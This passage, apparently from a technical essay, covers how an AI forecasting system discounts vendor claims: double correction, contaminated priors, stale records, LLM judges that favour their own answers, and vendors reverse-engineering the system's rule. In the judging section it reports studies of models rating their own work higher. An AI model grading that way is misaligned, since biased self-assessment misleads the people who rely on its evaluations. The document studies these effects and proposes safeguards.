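The system may discount a number that somebody has already discounted. Suppose it saves 24.7, an already corrected number, as the vendor's figure, and another part of the system corrects it again. The result is 16.6, which is lower than the system would have estimated without the vendor's claim. When this happens, outcomes repeatedly exceed the estimates, by about 6 points on average in this case. Labelling every stored number as raw or corrected should prevent the error.

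The prior estimate may already reflect the claim, because the model saw the vendor's advertising during training. If this raised the prior estimate from 20 to 28, the final estimate will be about 28 instead of 25, and the system will treat the claim as independent support for an estimate partly based on it. Contamination may also make the claim more persuasive, since Kawada and Kellis found that models accept wrong answers more readily if they were already leaning towards them.

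Signs of contamination include a prior estimate that is higher when the prompt names the product than when it only describes it, and a model that answers exactly 40 suspiciously often. A model trained before the vendor made the claim can provide a comparison. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's training cutoff, but they acknowledge that this can't prove the model had no information about the outcome. If the signs are strong, the system should base its prior estimate on the measured results of similar software instead of the model's memory.

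A system that discounts every source heavily will give estimates close to the prior, regardless of the number or its publisher. In the swap tests, raising the vendor's claim from 40 to 50 should raise the estimate by about 5 points, so a rise of only 1 or 2 points is a warning sign. The harness that Robinson and colleagues built has this problem, since it loses most of the benefit of good advice.

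A vendor's record can also become outdated. If the vendor now overshoots by 2 points instead of 12, subtracting 11.1 will make each estimate about 5 points too low. The system would need about six new outcomes to distinguish the change from noise. If it has noted that the vendor's incentive has changed, it can immediately give the old claims less weight and rely more on similar vendors until it has new results.

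Corrections borrowed from another system can fail in the same way. Language models often give probabilities too close to 50%, and a common remedy is to stretch them towards 0% or 100%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that this significantly improved its forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) took a fixed amount of stretching from earlier work, enough to turn 70% into 81%, and applied it to a different system, where the squared error rose by 1.7%.

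### When the system has a stake

A reasoning system may be an interested party. The company that trained its model may have published the reference number, or the system may have to grade an answer that the same model wrote. Most of the 2026 evidence is about grading.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced this bias slightly.

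Answer quality can't explain the bias, because the comparison is between different judges of the same answer. But a model that considers a treatment correct will both recommend it and give high marks to answers that recommend it, so the bias may partly come from consistent opinions. Either way, a model that grades its own answer is likely to miss its own mistakes, so its approval adds little evidence.

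A judge model's preference for its own work can decide which model comes first. In *K-Bench* (2026), by Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, three models graded the work of nine on 178 real scientific requests, using a ten-point scale. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge, yet it favoured its own work by 0.83 points relative to the other two judges. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 was 0.42 points, and both other judges put Claude first. Sol also ranked another OpenAI model second, while the others ranked it fourth, so a different model from the same developer may not be an independent judge. Grok 4.5 favoured its own work by only 0.11 points.

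Open models show the same tendency. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), Teja, Khan and colleagues had eleven of them grade answers to questions about images. Each favoured itself, by 2.6 percentage points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model.

Some apparent self-preference is a measurement problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model which prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose story ingredients from a shared list and then rate one another's choices. After they adjusted for choice quality and judge strictness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the models did not favour their own choices overall.

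That result suggests that recognising a familiar style may be part of the cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found stronger self-preference when judges recognised an answer as their own, especially in programming.

A label alone can change how a model rates something. In Chae and colleagues' study, the same choices scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called them the judge's own than when it attributed them to another model. Satla and Nagaraj found a difference of only 0.1 across 40 model versions. The models also corrected every wrong answer under both labels. A system's opinion of a source may change without affecting its final estimate, so a tester should look at the estimate.

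The system should hide authors' names and have a model from another developer do the grading. These studies don't show whether a model gives too much weight to its own developer's published numbers. A tester could find out by attributing the same benchmark score to that developer, to a competitor and to an unnamed company.

### Publishers who write for AI readers

Companies already adapt their writing to machines. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites 2023 research by Cao and colleagues, which found that firms changed how they wrote their financial filings once software was reading many of them. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) cites work by Engel that links how firms tag the data in their filings to their exposure to investors who use AI. Neither finding shows that firms slant their numbers more for machines, and clearer formatting may help every reader.

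An AI reader is easier to study than a human one because a vendor can test drafts on it. If the vendor submits claims of 40 and 50 and sees estimates of 24.7 and 30.0, it can calculate that a claim of 69 would produce an estimate of 40. Keeping the rule secret therefore gives little protection if the vendor can use the system, and it prevents honest vendors from finding mistakes in their records. A better defence is to investigate surprising claims before correcting them. The system would predict a claim of about 31, give or take 14, from this vendor, so it should request evidence before accepting a claim of 69.

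The system could make its rule harder to learn by varying it at random, but this would make its estimates worse. Randomly varying the amount it subtracts, with a standard deviation of 5, would raise the typical error from 6.9 to about 7.4. Updating the rule as new outcomes arrive also changes it, but improves accuracy.

Updating also gives the vendor a weak reason not to exaggerate. Suppose the system always uses the vendor's latest eight claims, and the vendor adds 10 points to its next one. The estimate for that claim rises by 5.3 points. Once customers have measured the result, the vendor's record looks more inflated and more erratic. This lowers the estimate for each of the next eight claims by about 0.7 points, if they resemble this one. The total loss is about 5.8 points, slightly more than the gain. A vendor that badly needs this sale, or doesn't expect to make eight more claims, would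 still exaggerate.

If the rule is public, vendors can dispute their records, but they can also see how much exaggeration the system is built to correct for. As in the signal-jamming model, a vendor that stopped exaggerating would be at a disadvantage at first, because the system's estimates for it would be about 6 points too low until its record improved. The system can reduce this disadvantage by accepting outside evidence, such as an independent trial, in place of the record.

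The system should probably publish its rule and each vendor's record, but not disclose in advance which claims it will check with customers. Vendors could then see how to earn a smaller discount without knowing which exaggerations would go unnoticed. Choosing the claims at random would also keep the record free of selection bias.
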